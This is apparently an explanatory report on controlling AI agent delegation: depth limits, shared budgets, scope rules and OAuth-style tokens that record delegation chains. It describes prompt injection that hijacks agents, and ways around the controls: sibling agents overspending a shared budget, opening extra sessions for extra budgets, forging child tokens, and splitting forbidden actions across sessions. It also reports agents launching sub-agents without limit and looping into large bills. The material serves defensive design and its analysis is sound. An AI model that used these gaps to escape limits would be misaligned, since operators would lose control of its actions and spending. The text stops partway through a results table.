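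Ehrlich and Blackman argue that the chain of delegation must end because every sub-agent has to hand over less work than it received. The work keeps shrinking until nothing is left worth delegating. Mathematicians call such a process well-founded, meaning that it cannot go down forever.

The argument works when the task comes in whole pieces and the agents describe it honestly, but even then the chain can be very long. Suppose a sub-agent at depth 1 receives 100 files to check. It keeps one and hands over 99, the next keeps one and hands over 98, and the chain ends at depth 100 with an agent that has one file. In general, the rule allows a depth equal to the number of files the first sub-agent receives. Here, that means 100 sub-agents do a job that one could have done, whereas Claude Code's default would have stopped the chain at depth 3.

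Many tasks can be divided into ever smaller parts. An agent told to improve a report can keep "a final check of the tone" and hand over everything else, and the next agent can keep a final check of the headings and hand over the rest. Requiring each agent to hand over "less than before" doesn't limit how many times this can happen unless the part kept has a minimum size. The amount handed over could halve each time and never reach zero. The two entries are also just text that the model writes about itself. The paper describes no measurement of the work and no later check that the sub-agent did the part it claimed to keep, so "guarantee" seems too strong a word.

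### Launches exempt from LCM's rule

The rule doesn't apply to the originating agent, which can hand its whole task to one sub-agent. This does little harm, since that sub-agent must keep part of the task if it delegates in turn. The rule also doesn't apply to agents that can only read and explore, because they can't launch other agents.

The exemption for parallel work is harder to defend. LCM requires no declaration when an agent splits its work among two or more sub-agents at the same time. Ehrlich and Blackman reason that agents working side by side do not form a chain. That is true of a single split, but if each sub-agent can split its work again, the splits form a branching chain. With two sub-agents per split, there are 1,024 sub-agents at depth 10. Unless another part of the software prevents it, an agent that can't pass its task unchanged to one sub-agent could pass it unchanged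 to two.

LCM's Agentic-Map tool allows this kind of nesting by design. It launches a sub-agent for every item in a list, and those sub-agents can use the same tool. In the paper's example, it launches a sub-agent for each of several code repositories, and each of those launches one for each file. With 50 repositories of 200 files, there would be 10,050 sub-agents. Each might have a sensible job, and the rule about kept work would not limit the cost. Ehrlich and Blackman report that nested use has not grown out of control in their experience, "likely because" each level works on something smaller.

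### How far the evidence for LCM goes

The paper reports no excessive or runaway delegation in its evaluation, and presents this as confirmation that the rule is enough without a depth limit. However, the evaluation used OOLONG, which tests how well models answer questions about very long inputs, not whether they delegate too much. In one task, the model had to count how many of 3,182 questions asked about an "entity". The inputs ranged from 8,000 to a million tokens. Volt averaged 74.8 and Claude Code 70.3, both with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main model.

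Volt's result on the OOLONG tasks is respectable for managing long inputs, but it has very little to do with whether agents delegate forever. Volt did the tasks largely with a tool called LLM-Map, which sends each item on a list to a model as a separate request. Those requests have no tools and can't launch anything, so they don't count as agents here. Much of the evaluation may not have involved any sub-agent trying to launch another.

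Ehrlich and Blackman don't report how many times that happened, how deep the chains went, or how often the software rejected a launch. They also didn't run the test with the rule switched off, so Volt might have avoided runaway chains even without it. A better test would use long, vague tasks that an agent is likely to delegate, run them with and without the rule, and count the sub-agents.

In the paper's defense, the idea does catch the exact failure it was designed for.

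LCM's rule also catches pointless hand-overs early. A depth limit of five lets five sub-agents receive the same task before the last one has to do it, while LCM would stop the sub-agent at depth 1 from passing it on. A program could use both, so that the depth limit would stop agents that had learned to satisfy the rule while still passing the task on.

### Known cases of runaway launching

The best-known case comes from Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research system, in which early versions launched 50 sub-agents for simple queries. If the lead agent launched all 50 itself, the tree had a depth of 1, and neither program's depth limit would have prevented it. LCM's rule wouldn't have applied either, both because the lead was the originating agent and because the sub-agents worked in parallel. OpenClaw's default limit would have blocked the sixth active sub-agent and Claude Code's the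 21st, but the lead agent could still have launched all 50 in successive rounds.

So a limit on depth, which is the one that developers have argued over and changed most, misses the clearest example of the problem.

Depth limits have also failed. After Anthropic introduced nesting in June, it had to fix a bug that let foreground sub-agents, the ones whose parent waits for them, launch nested chains of unlimited depth. The limit of five levels had applied only to background sub-agents. Anthropic's *What's new* (2026) had described the limit as applying to background chains, but the release note did not make this distinction.

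The cap of 20 seems to be a response to the other kind of failure. Ishikawa says it is meant to keep a single message from launching an unlimited number of background agents.

A fix in a company's own list of changes is decent evidence that a fault was real, because the company has little reason to invent one. But each of these entries is only a line long and omits the number of sub-agents, the cost, and the number of users affected. A fault that launched eight levels of sub-agents once in testing would look the same as one that used up the monthly allowance of hundreds of people. The entries therefore don't show whether runaway launching is common or expensive.

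Anthropic has also returned to its 2025 method of changing the instructions. Two days before it introduced the cap, it released a version with instructions for Claude not to launch sub-agents unless the user asked for them or named a type of agent. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.215* (2026) adds that Claude was no longer to treat a word such as "thorough", or a task with several parts, as an automatic reason to launch more. A model can ignore instructions, so they can't replace limits that the software enforces. But those limits apply equally to wasteful and useful launches, so both programs would allow four sub-agents on a question that needed none.

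## Bounded Agents: a single budget for a whole chain of delegation

An operator who can't predict how many sub-agents a task needs could leave the number open and limit what they can do in total. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes such a design. When a person gives an agent a task, the operator's software opens a session with a set of permissions and a budget. Both apply to every agent further down the chain.

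A budget can catch problems that limits on delegation depth and the number of agents miss. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a team of four agents, two of which kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until a $47,000 bill arrived. Any sensible cap on the number of agents would have allowed a team of four.

### The chain and the scope rule

Muruaga writes a delegation chain as C = ⟨p₀, p₁, …, pₙ⟩. The person is p₀, the originating agent is p₁, and each later p is an agent that received its authority from the one before. In the heat pump example, the user is p₀, the orchestrator p₁, the researcher p₂ and the searcher p₃.

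Each member of the chain has a scope, S, with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions that no session may contain (X). X is included because two permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that may read confidential documents and email outsiders can leak the documents without exceeding either permission.

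The scope of each new agent follows from one rule:

S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

Here S(pᵢ) is the new agent's scope, S(pᵢ₋₁) is the scope of whoever delegated to it, and S_role(pᵢ) is what the operator allows for that role. The symbol ⊓ means that the new agent gets only the resources, actions and data classes that appear in both scopes, and is bound by every forbidden combination from either. If the researcher may read the web and the sales folder, and the searcher role allows the web and the customer database, the searcher may read only the web.

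This rule is enough for permissions, but not for money. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, point out that two sub-agents can hold the same narrow scope, but only one of them can use the last unit of a budget. For example, two searchers can read the same folder, but only one can spend the last $10.

### Six ceilings, and who sets the figures

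The delegation budget is B = (δ_max, β_max, ρ_max, σ_max, κ, cost_max). Each entry is a ceiling:

| Ceiling | What it limits | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| δ_max, depth | The length of the delegation chain | Software counts the hand-overs |
| β_max, cumulative blast radius | The total damage that the agents' actions could do | Somebody scores each resource from 0 to 1 |
| ρ_max, irreversible effects | Actions that nobody can undo | Software counts them, once somebody has decided which actions qualify |
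| σ_max, sensitivity class | The most sensitive data the agents may handle | Somebody labels the data |
| κ, cross-domain composition | Combining actions from different domains | Somebody decides where one domain ends and another begins |
| cost_max, compute cost | The cost of running the agents | Software meters the use and applies the provider's prices |

Only depth and compute cost need no human judgement, though the cost of a model call is uncertain until the call finishes. The blast score needs the most judgement. By default, it is 0.4 times the share of people and systems affected, plus 0.4 times how irreversible the damage would be, plus 0.2 times the sensitivity of the data. Muruaga's illustrative scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for an email to an outsider and 0.88 for a production database. Equal weights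 would reverse the order of the customer record and the email, at about 0.77 and 0.73, so even the ranking depends on the weights someone chooses.

The budget doesn't limit how much money agents pay out. A payment may count as an irreversible effect, but the design doesn't check the details of a permitted action. A $15,000 transfer would therefore use one irreversible effect, the same as a $15 transfer, unless the operator added a separate check.

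### Checking one proposed action

A gateway outside the model enforces the scope and the budget. Every tool call has to pass through it. Suppose the searcher wants to email the national statistics office to ask for a spreadsheet of heat pump sales. The gateway allows the email only if it passes all six checks:

1. **Identity.** The request must come from a verified member of the chain.
2. **Scope and budget.** The searcher must have permission to send emails, to contact that address and to use the data in the message. The email must not complete a forbidden combination with anything that agents have already done in the session. It must also fit under all six ceilings.
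3. **Context.** The request must belong to this task and this version of the policy, so that nobody can replay a request from another session.
4. **Approval.** The software computes an impact score from the email's irreversibility, blast radius and sensitivity. Above a set threshold, the email needs a single-use approval, which becomes invalid if the searcher changes the recipient or the text.
5. **Evidence.** The log must be reachable. If it isn't, the gateway refuses the action.
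6. **Intent.** The email must fit the purpose declared when the session began. The operator can choose whether a mismatch blocks the action or only adds a warning to the log.

If the email passes, the gateway deducts from the budget, records the action and lets the email through. If an agent in the session had already read a confidential price forecast, the second check could block the email, even though the searcher had permission to send it.

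### Why the agent doesn't keep its own accounts

Muruaga's main concern is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the model follows them. If the running total were part of the model's context, the same attack could change it. A sub-agent also can't reliably know the total, because it can't see what its siblings have spent.

Even without an attacker, models are poor at judging their own spending. *BAGEN* (2026) tested five leading agents and found that they were consistently too optimistic and kept working on tasks that were unlikely to succeed. Stopping early would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs.

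Budget ceilings may only go down along the chain. Otherwise, an agent could get a bigger budget by launching a sub-agent. A research agent with $20 left could launch a search agent with $200 and have it do the expensive work. *Concordat* (2026) describes a real fault of this kind in software that deducts a sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An early version of the software accepted negative amounts, so a parent that gave a sub-agent minus $50 would have gained $50. The next version fixed this.

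Muruaga suggests setting each agent's blast-radius ceiling at 0.7 times the one above it. If the user's ceiling is 1, the orchestrator's is 0.7, the researcher's 0.49 and the searcher's about 0.34. Under the illustrative scores, the researcher could use one shared document, and the searcher could change two calendar entries but not three.

Each agent also inherits the amount its parent has already used. Muruaga proves, working down the chain one hop at a time, that the two rules together guarantee no agent can reach more than its parent could. But if the researcher uses the shared document before launching the searcher, the searcher starts with 0.40 used against a ceiling of 0.34, so it can't do anything that has a blast score.

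### Thirty-one agents and $100

Suppose an originating agent has a compute limit of $100. It launches five sub-agents, and each of those launches five more, so the tree has 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 agents. The user could pay up to 31 × $100 = $3,100 if each agent has its own $100 limit, but at most $100 if they all share one.

Forbidding agents to pass on a limit higher than their own doesn't prevent the larger bill, because they can still give that same limit to every agent they launch. Even if each agent's limit were 0.7 times that of the agent that launched it, the agents could together spend $100 + 5 × $70 + 25 × $49 = $1,675.

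It isn't entirely clear whether agents in Muruaga's design share one running total or keep separate ones. The software keeps one authorisation state for the session, which suggests a shared total. But the formal definitions follow a single chain, and the proof requires only that each agent inherit what its parent had used. The proof would still hold if the 25 agents in the lowest layer each started from their parent's total and then kept separate totals. Anyone building the design for a branching tree should therefore add a rule that every agent in the session counts its use against the same total.

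The other way to stay within $100 is to split it. Ye and Tan require the budgets that a parent hands out to add up to no more than its own. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) applies a similar rule to a planned tree before the first model call, and also counts the parent's own costs. This limit takes effect earlier than any running total can, but it only works if the tree's shape is known in advance.

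Whether the agents share the limit or split it, launching more of them no longer raises the total they can spend. A tree of 3,905 sub-agents can spend no more than a single agent, and nobody has to decide whether a resumed agent counts as a new one.

### How two siblings can overspend

A shared limit can still fail when agents work at the same time. Say the agents have spent $80 of the $100, and two siblings each request a $15 search. The software checks the first request, finds $20 left and approves it. Before recording that cost, it checks the second request, still finds $20 left and approves that too. The two searches bring the total to $110.

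The remedy is to reserve the money before the action. The software checks the balance and sets aside $15 in one indivisible step, so only $5 is left for the second sibling, which has to wait or give up. If the first search costs only $9, the other $6 goes back into the pool. Muruaga's gateway updates the budget in one indivisible step before each action, but the check has to be part of that step too. Otherwise both siblings could pass the check before either update.

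Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested this with three sub-agents and a shared cap of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. One model call cost 23 units, so three calls cost 69. The sub-agents overspent in all 30 trials without reservations, and never with them. Khan had turned off the model's randomness, so the trials were nearly identical. They show that the fault is real, but not how often it would happen in practice. Khan's catalogue of reported cost problems in agent software has 11 entries on delegation to several agents.

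Reserving budget can leave some of it unused, because the software has to guess the cost of each call in advance. Khan's program reserved 31 units for each call that cost 23. Two reservations together would have exceeded the cap of 60, so only one of the three sub-agents got to work. In a larger set of calls, the default estimate was 6.2 times the actual cost on average. At that rate, agents could have reserved an entire $100 budget for work that would cost about $16. Counting the tokens more exactly nearly removes the excess but adds roughly one to two seconds per call. Some reasoning models also produce billable hidden tokens that the program can't limit, so even a cautious estimate may be too low.

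Lost messages cause a further problem, which Zhu and Wang illustrate with a budget of two payments, one each for agents A and B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the confirmation gets lost, and after a while the software marks A as failed and returns its allowance to the parent. B spends that allowance on another payment, and then A's original payment goes through, so the agents have made three payments on a budget of two.

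Zhu and Wang keep the money reserved until there is reliable evidence of what happened, even if some of it is never released. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, charges the full reserved amount when the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement. Muruaga gives no rule for this case.

### Can one sub-agent starve the others?

In a shared pool, one sub-agent could spend $95 on a hopeless search and leave $5 for the other 30. An attacker who hijacked that sub-agent could do this on purpose. The user would lose no more than the agreed $100, but might get nothing for it.

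Splitting the money equally prevents this, but gives each of the 31 agents only about $3.23, regardless of the size of its task. In Khan's experiment, an equal split of the 60 units gave each of the three sub-agents 20 units, less than the 31 units each needed to reserve, so none could start. When Khan raised the cap to 100 units, all three ran. An equal split can therefore leave every agent with too little to start, unless the parent can take back unused money and redistribute it.

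A better reply is to put smaller limits inside the shared one. *Agent libOS* counts each use of resources against the limits of the agent responsible and every agent above it in the chain. An operator could give the originating agent $100, each of its five sub-agents $30, and each of the 25 agents below them $10. If one of those 25 spends $8, the software deducts $8 from that agent's limit, its parent's and the originating agent's. One of the 25 can therefore waste at most $10 on a hopeless search, and a whole branch can waste at most $30. The sub-agents' limits add up to more than $100, but the originating agent's limit still caps total spending at $100.

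The software could also make sub-agents wait instead of refusing them. In Khan's experiment, the first call would have left 37 units after the refund, enough for a second sub-agent to reserve its 31, but not for the third. An operator might also hold back some of the budget for the originating agent, since 30 good reports are of little use if that agent has no money left to combine them.

One good reason to split a budget in advance remains, which is that parts of a system may lose contact with each other. Zhu and Wang show that when this happens, the parts can't all keep spending from a common pool without risking an overspend. Each part can safely use only money that already belongs to it alone.

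### What the tests of Bounded Agents cover

The paper reports 3,154 test cases, some of which overlap. Most of them concern theft and sabotage. In the most demanding tests, Muruaga assumed that an attacker had taken over the model. AgentDojo, a public benchmark, gives an agent tasks in office work, banking, travel and the chat program Slack. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, the test program inserted the attacker's call itself, so it didn't matter whether the model would have resisted. Two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, tested the rules without a live model:

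| Attack | Success without the design | Success with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| AgentDojo, sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |

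These strong results against theft depend on someone having listed the right forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of the InjecAgent thefts succeeded. Attacks that did direct harm often needed only one permitted action, which no list of combinations can catch. Progent, an earlier system for controlling agents' privileges, also stopped every attack in a matched comparison on AgentDojo, with about the same loss of useful work.

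In AgentDojo runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks the agent completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve risky actions, and by 13.9 points when the gateway refused them. Speed is much less of a concern. The median check took about 0.05 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took no more than 0.24. These times are from an idle laptop and exclude delays from a network or from writing to a remote log.

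The results provide little evidence about the shared budget. Forbidden combinations and the declared purpose accounted for nearly all of the blocking in the AgentDojo tests. The budget appears in some of the 99 tests of delegation chains, all of which came out as expected, and in one of Muruaga's own attacks, where the gateway refused a third transfer under a limit of two. Muruaga describes no test in which sibling agents spend at the same time.

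Muruaga also acknowledges that the benchmarks are synthetic, that nobody has checked the proofs by machine, and that an attacker can get around the forbidden combinations by reading a file in one session and sending it in another. The budget presumably has the same gap, because it also applies per session. Opening ten sessions would give someone ten budgets of $100, so a rule built on this design would have to count sessions instead of agents.

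### Optional depth bounds in Overlaying Governance

Depth is one of the six ceilings in every Bounded Agents budget. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) treats a depth limit as optional. Its framework stores each delegation as a link in a graph of people, agents and resources. An agent may open a document only if it is active in the right part of the organisation and valid links lead back from it to a person who may open the document. The software follows the links again at every request, so if the user withdraws the first delegation, every agent below loses access at the next check unless another valid chain supports it.

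Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation, which an operator can partly combine:

- Full delegation lets the agent do anything its delegator may do.
- Scoped delegation covers only some actions or resources.
- Conditional delegation applies only in certain circumstances, such as inside the company's network.
- Depth-bounded delegation allows at most K further hand-overs.
- Temporal delegation expires.
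- Group delegation needs approval from several people, for example two out of three.

With K = 0, the agent can't delegate at all. The underlying rules have no general way to count, so the operator would have to write a separate relation for each level from 0 to K. This is manageable for a small K, but Ibrahim and Li leave it out of their core model and don't report testing it. In their speed tests, chains went at most two hops beyond the first agent. The typical check took less than 7 milliseconds, but in the largest cases the average check took more than twice as long as it did without the agents.

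Like other depth limits, K doesn't limit how many agents each agent can launch, and something outside the framework would have to track the agents' total spending. Ibrahim and Li already allow for outside checks, which they suggest for group approval, and a shared budget could work the same way. The check would use the graph to identify whose authority an agent is using and the budget to see whether any of that authority is left.

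## Recording who delegated to whom in access tokens

A shared budget works only if the software managing it can identify which chain of agents each request came from. Inside one company, a gateway such as Muruaga's can look that up in the company's records. But when the searcher in the heat pump example asks the national statistics office for a table of sales, the office can't see those records and has only the information sent with the request.

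The office usually receives an access token, a short piece of text that a program presents to show that it may use a service. Tokens tend to identify a user, a device or a program. Several groups of engineers want them to record the whole delegation chain. The office could then see that the searcher works for the researcher, the researcher for the orchestrator, and the orchestrator for a particular person.

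### What an identifier can name

A record of who delegated to whom is only as precise as the names in it. Suppose the researcher launches fifty searchers, which all run the same program on the same model. How many names the statistics office sees depends on the kind of identifier:

| Identifier | What it names | Names for the 50 searchers |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The trained model | One, shared with everyone else who uses the model |
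| Product name | The agent program, such as Claude Code | One, shared with everyone else who uses the product |
| Client identifier | A program that somebody has registered with the server that issues tokens | One, if they share a registration |
| Instance identifier | One running copy | Fifty |

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 sources, similarly distinguishes between the model, the configured agent and the running process. It adds a fourth kind of identity, the authority a person has delegated, which any of the other three can carry.

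The difference matters most when copies share a credential, which is a secret, such as a key, that a program uses to prove who it is. If the fifty searchers share one key, each can prove only that it has the key. When one of them uploads a confidential spreadsheet, the service's log shows the key and the time, but not which searcher used it. Adding a name such as "searcher-14" to the request doesn't help, because the other forty-nine could write the same name. The service can cancel the key, but that stops all fifty searchers.

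In a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee, which Otsuka and colleagues cite, 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. Shared keys distort counts. If hundreds of copies of an agent vote in an online poll with the same key, a service would find one agent by counting keys but hundreds by counting votes.

### Identifiers for single instances

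*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes how to name single instances of an AI system. It defines an instance as one context window and the user who started it, which is roughly one chat session. An instance's identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. Every copy of the system shares the first part, and the second part is unique to the instance.

The ID can also include or link to other information, such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. An investigator who has one sub-agent's ID can use the ancestor IDs to trace the delegation back to the originating agent.

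In the paper's example, a user has an agent run a phone scam. The agent launches sub-agents through several different deployers, and each sub-agent makes calls through the same phone company. The company stores each sub-agent's ID with its call records. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find the user anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs may only save time.

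Anyone who adopts such identifiers has to decide when a new instance begins, which affects every later count. The paper tentatively suggests that a saved conversation keeps its ID when the user reloads it, but that regenerating an answer creates a new instance. A searcher that the researcher resumes nine times would therefore still be one instance, while a user who regenerates an answer nine times in a chat would have ten.

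Deployers also can't see every launch. A user could run a program at home that combines the answers of two hosted instances, and neither deployer would know a third system existed. A user could also break the link between two instances by copying text from one into the other by hand. A deployer might catch this by comparing the inputs of all the user's instances, but Chan and colleagues consider that invasive and would reserve it for high-stakes uses. They recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without IDs use services.

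Identifiers must also be verifiable, because an attacker could invent an ID or copy a real one and attach it to a different agent. A signature from a trusted server can help services detect invented IDs, and services have accepted signed tokens for years.

### A token with three agents in it

OAuth is the standard used when an app requests permission to read a user's calendar. If the user agrees, an authorisation server gives the app an access token. The calendar service checks this token, so the app never needs the user's password.

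*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), written by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues in 2020, extends OAuth so that a program can trade one token for another. It is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

In the heat pump example, the user authorises the orchestrator. The researcher later sends the authorisation server a token that represents the user, together with one that proves its own identity. It receives a new token that names them both. The searcher then does the same. If the server records every step, the searcher's token might contain this:

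```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://statistics.example.com",
  "exp": 1791370800,
  "scope": "sales:read",
  "sub": "user@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "searcher",
    "act": {
      "sub": "researcher",
      "act": {
        "sub": "orchestrator"
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The first four lines give the server that issued the token, the service that should accept it, the time it expires and what it permits. The outer `sub`, short for subject, is the user the agents are acting for. The `act` entry, short for actor, names the agent now using the token. Each `act` inside another names an earlier agent, so the most deeply nested one names the orchestrator, which came first.

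This shows one chain, from the searcher back to the user, but not the searcher's forty-nine siblings. The standard doesn't require a separate name for each instance, so if they all appear in their own tokens as "searcher", the office can't tell them apart. The nesting also isn't a reliable measure of depth, because an agent that exchanges its token twice, perhaps to reach a second service, can appear in the chain twice.

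### How the chain gets lost

Jones and colleagues distinguish delegation from impersonation. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it acts for the user. With impersonation, the service can't distinguish the agent from the user. A searcher that sends the server the user's token without proof of its own identity can get at most an impersonation token.

The searcher could also skip the exchange and request an ordinary token in its own name, as a program does when it fetches public data for itself. The statistics office would see something different in each case:

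| How the searcher gets its token | Subject | Current actor | Earlier actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange with delegation | User | Searcher | Researcher, orchestrator |
| Exchange with impersonation | User | Not shown | Not shown |
| Fresh token in its own name | Searcher | Not shown | Not shown |

All three tokens can be valid and might get the searcher its table. But with the fresh token, the office can't tell whether a user was involved. If the searcher serves several researchers, its requests for all of them look the same.

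Even after a proper exchange, by default cancelling the old token doesn't cancel the new one. If an operator cancels the orchestrator's token, the searchers may therefore carry on until their own tokens expire.

### Earlier actors don't count for access

A service that receives the token above may consider only the outer entries and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. Jones and colleagues describe earlier actors as "informational only".

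Suppose the statistics office learns that a malicious web page has taken over the researcher. The searcher's token lists the researcher as an earlier actor, but if the office follows the standard, it can't refuse the request for that reason. It would have to block the searcher or the user, or persuade the authorisation server's operator to stop issuing tokens to the researcher.

The rule also affects thresholds. An office could not use the nested entries to serve at most fifty searchers per orchestrator, because refusing the 51st would be an access decision. It could count the orchestrator's appearances afterwards and flag it for review, since the nested entries are meant as a history.

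The rule makes some sense, because the authorisation server alone writes the list and none of the agents has to confirm it. The list also doesn't show what each agent was allowed to pass on. If the orchestrator could only read sales figures but the searcher's token also permits changing them, the names alone don't show that something went wrong.

### Liu's signed delegation records

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping `act` and adding a second entry, `delegation_chain`, with a signed record of each delegation between agents. Each record gives the delegating agent, the agent that received the authority, and the time. It can also include the permissions at that step and a short description of the work.

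The searcher's token would have two records, starting with the newest. The first covers the hand-over from researcher to searcher, and the second covers the one from orchestrator to researcher. The user's grant to the orchestrator is the starting point and doesn't get a record, although the records can refer to where the company stored the user's consent. The recipient in the newest record must match the current actor in `act`.

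The authorisation server has to sign every record. Liu and colleagues recommend that the delegating agent sign too, but don't require it. The second signature prevents a compromised server from inventing a hand-over on its own, and prevents the researcher from later denying having delegated to the searcher.

Before issuing a token, the server checks that the new permissions don't exceed the old ones. It can also ask the user to approve the hand-over, which Liu and colleagues recommend when the receiving agent is new, the operation is risky, or the work passes to another organisation. This approval step resembles the pause that Chan and colleagues proposed for agents with many sub-agents, but it comes before the sub-agent starts work. If each of the fifty searchers has its own instance identifier, however, each is a new agent, and the user could face fifty approval screens. The draft allows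 a standing approval for a whole class of agents, which avoids the repeated requests but means the user no longer approves each agent individually.

The draft covers only delegation chains that run in a single line. If two researchers delegate parts of one task to the same searcher, their chains meet at that searcher. Liu and colleagues leave such cases for later.

### Asor's chain of shrinking permissions

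In Liu's design, agents must contact the authorisation server for every hand-over. Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, wants a service to be able to check the whole chain itself. The searcher would present the orchestrator's token, the researcher's and its own, and the office would confirm that each one permits no more than the one before it.

Suppose the researcher may read sales tables, up to 5,000 rows at a time, until three o'clock. It asks for a token that would let the searcher read and edit up to 8,000 rows at a time until four. As under Muruaga's scope rule, the new token will permit only the overlap, which is reading up to 5,000 rows at a time until three. But here the office can repeat the comparison itself, without trusting the company that made the tokens to have done it properly.

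Asor defines what "no more" means for several kinds of limit. A maximum may stay the same or fall, and a list of allowed values may lose entries but not gain any. If the researcher's token has a row limit and the searcher's has none, the office must refuse the request, because a missing limit means unlimited rows. The office must also refuse if it doesn't recognise a type of limit.

Each token after the first includes a fingerprint of its parent, a short code calculated from the parent's exact text. If the searcher presented its token alongside a different parent with broader permissions, the fingerprint wouldn't match. The office also checks the signatures, the depth and the expiry times. It makes the searcher prove that it holds the private key named in its token, so somebody who copies the token without the key can't use it.

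All this works without contacting an authorisation server, apart from an occasional download of a list of cancelled tokens. Until the office downloads the latest list, it may accept a token that somebody has cancelled. Asor therefore recommends that the tokens at the end of a chain last only seconds or minutes.

In the draft, a trusted key must sign the first token, but the instructions don't specify whose key must sign the later ones, which looks like a serious gap. Presumably it should be the parent agent's. If a service accepted a signature from any key, someone who copied the researcher's token could write a child token for their own agent, with a matching fingerprint and a key they controlled. In *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a similar draft from Huawei, the parent signs each new token with the key named in its own token.

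Asor's design limits depth but not fan-out. At the suggested depth limit of 5, a chain can have an originating agent and four layers below it, which allows 780 sub-agents with a fan-out of five. Each token's limits apply only to that token, so fifty sibling searchers limited to 5,000 rows each could read 250,000 rows in total. Asor leaves any limit on fan-out to the system that issues the tokens.

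Checking tokens without a server also makes agents harder to count. In Liu's design, the authorisation server issues every token, so it can count the fifty that the researcher requests. In Li's design, agents can create tokens for their sub-agents without notifying any server. A service such as a statistics office could count the searchers that contact it, but if the researcher sent ten to each of five services, each would count only ten.

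### Drafts, not standards

Liu's and Asor's proposals are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF, and are not standards. An Internet-Draft expires after six months unless a new version replaces it, and IETF rules allow others to cite it only as work in progress. To become a standard, a draft needs IETF approval after public review, which *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* received.

In July 2026, the IETF's tracker listed the draft by Liu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, as an individual submission. That first version expires on 8 December 2026. Asor's draft, also a first version, is dated 27 August and expires on 28 February 2027. Both are labelled "Standards Track", which is the status their authors hope they will reach.

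There are also competing proposals. In April, McGuinness (2026) argued in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that OAuth had no consistent way to represent delegated actors across its different kinds of token, or to classify those actors by type. In June, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) proposed six ways to record a chain in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, some of which disclose only part of it. A company might reasonably prefer partial disclosure, since a full chain shows outsiders how its agents are organised. Li's draft in July brought the total to five proposals in four months, and a service that supports one of them won't necessarily support the others.

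### Tokens that grow with each delegation

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) goes further than the drafts by including working software and test results. The Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses invocation-bound capability tokens, which come in two forms.

The compact form is for a single delegation, such as an agent calling one tool. It is an ordinary signed token that lists the issuer, the agent, the permissions, a budget, a maximum depth and an expiry time. Nobody can add to it after the issuer signs it, so if the agent needs to delegate further, the issuer has to replace it with a token in the chained form.

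A chained token is a series of signed blocks. To delegate, an agent writes a new block that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and gives a reason for the hand-over. It signs the block with its own key and adds it to the end of the token. It doesn't need to contact the issuer. Prakash's example has four blocks:

| Block | Who signs it | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| 0, authority | The system that starts the chain | Any tool, $5.00, at most three delegations |
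| 1, delegation | Orchestrator | A research agent may search and browse, with $0.50 |
| 2, delegation | Research agent | A temporary sub-agent may search, with $0.10 |
| 3, completion | Temporary sub-agent | Finished, at a cost of $0.03, with a fingerprint of the result |

When the sub-agent calls a search tool, the tool's server checks every signature and then checks that the request meets the conditions in every block. A search request passes, but a browsing request would fail because block 2 leaves browsing out. If the research agent had written "email" into block 2, sending email would still fail because block 1 doesn't allow it. A new block can therefore add restrictions but can't remove any. The server also rejects tokens that have expired, exceed the maximum depth or are missing the reason for a hand-over.

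The conditions are written in Datalog, a small language for logical rules. For most uses, Prakash recommends four fixed templates, which cover the permitted tools, the budget, the depth and the expiry time. More complicated rules are possible, but an attacker could write one that takes the server a very long time to evaluate.

Each dollar figure is a ceiling for only one token, and the server doesn't track spending. Capping what several sub-agents spend together therefore still requires a running total like the one in *Bounded Agents*.

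OAuth's token exchange can record the original delegation chain in nested `act` entries, contrary to Prakash's claim that it leaves no record. The better argument for AIP is that the server doesn't have to include those entries, and that services must not use the ones for earlier actors to decide what to allow.

### The tests of AIP

Prakash tested two versions of the software, one in the programming language Rust and one in Python, all on a single Apple computer:

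| Test | Runs | Result |
|---|---:|---|
| Checking a compact token | 1,000 | 0.049 ms in Rust, 0.189 ms in Python |
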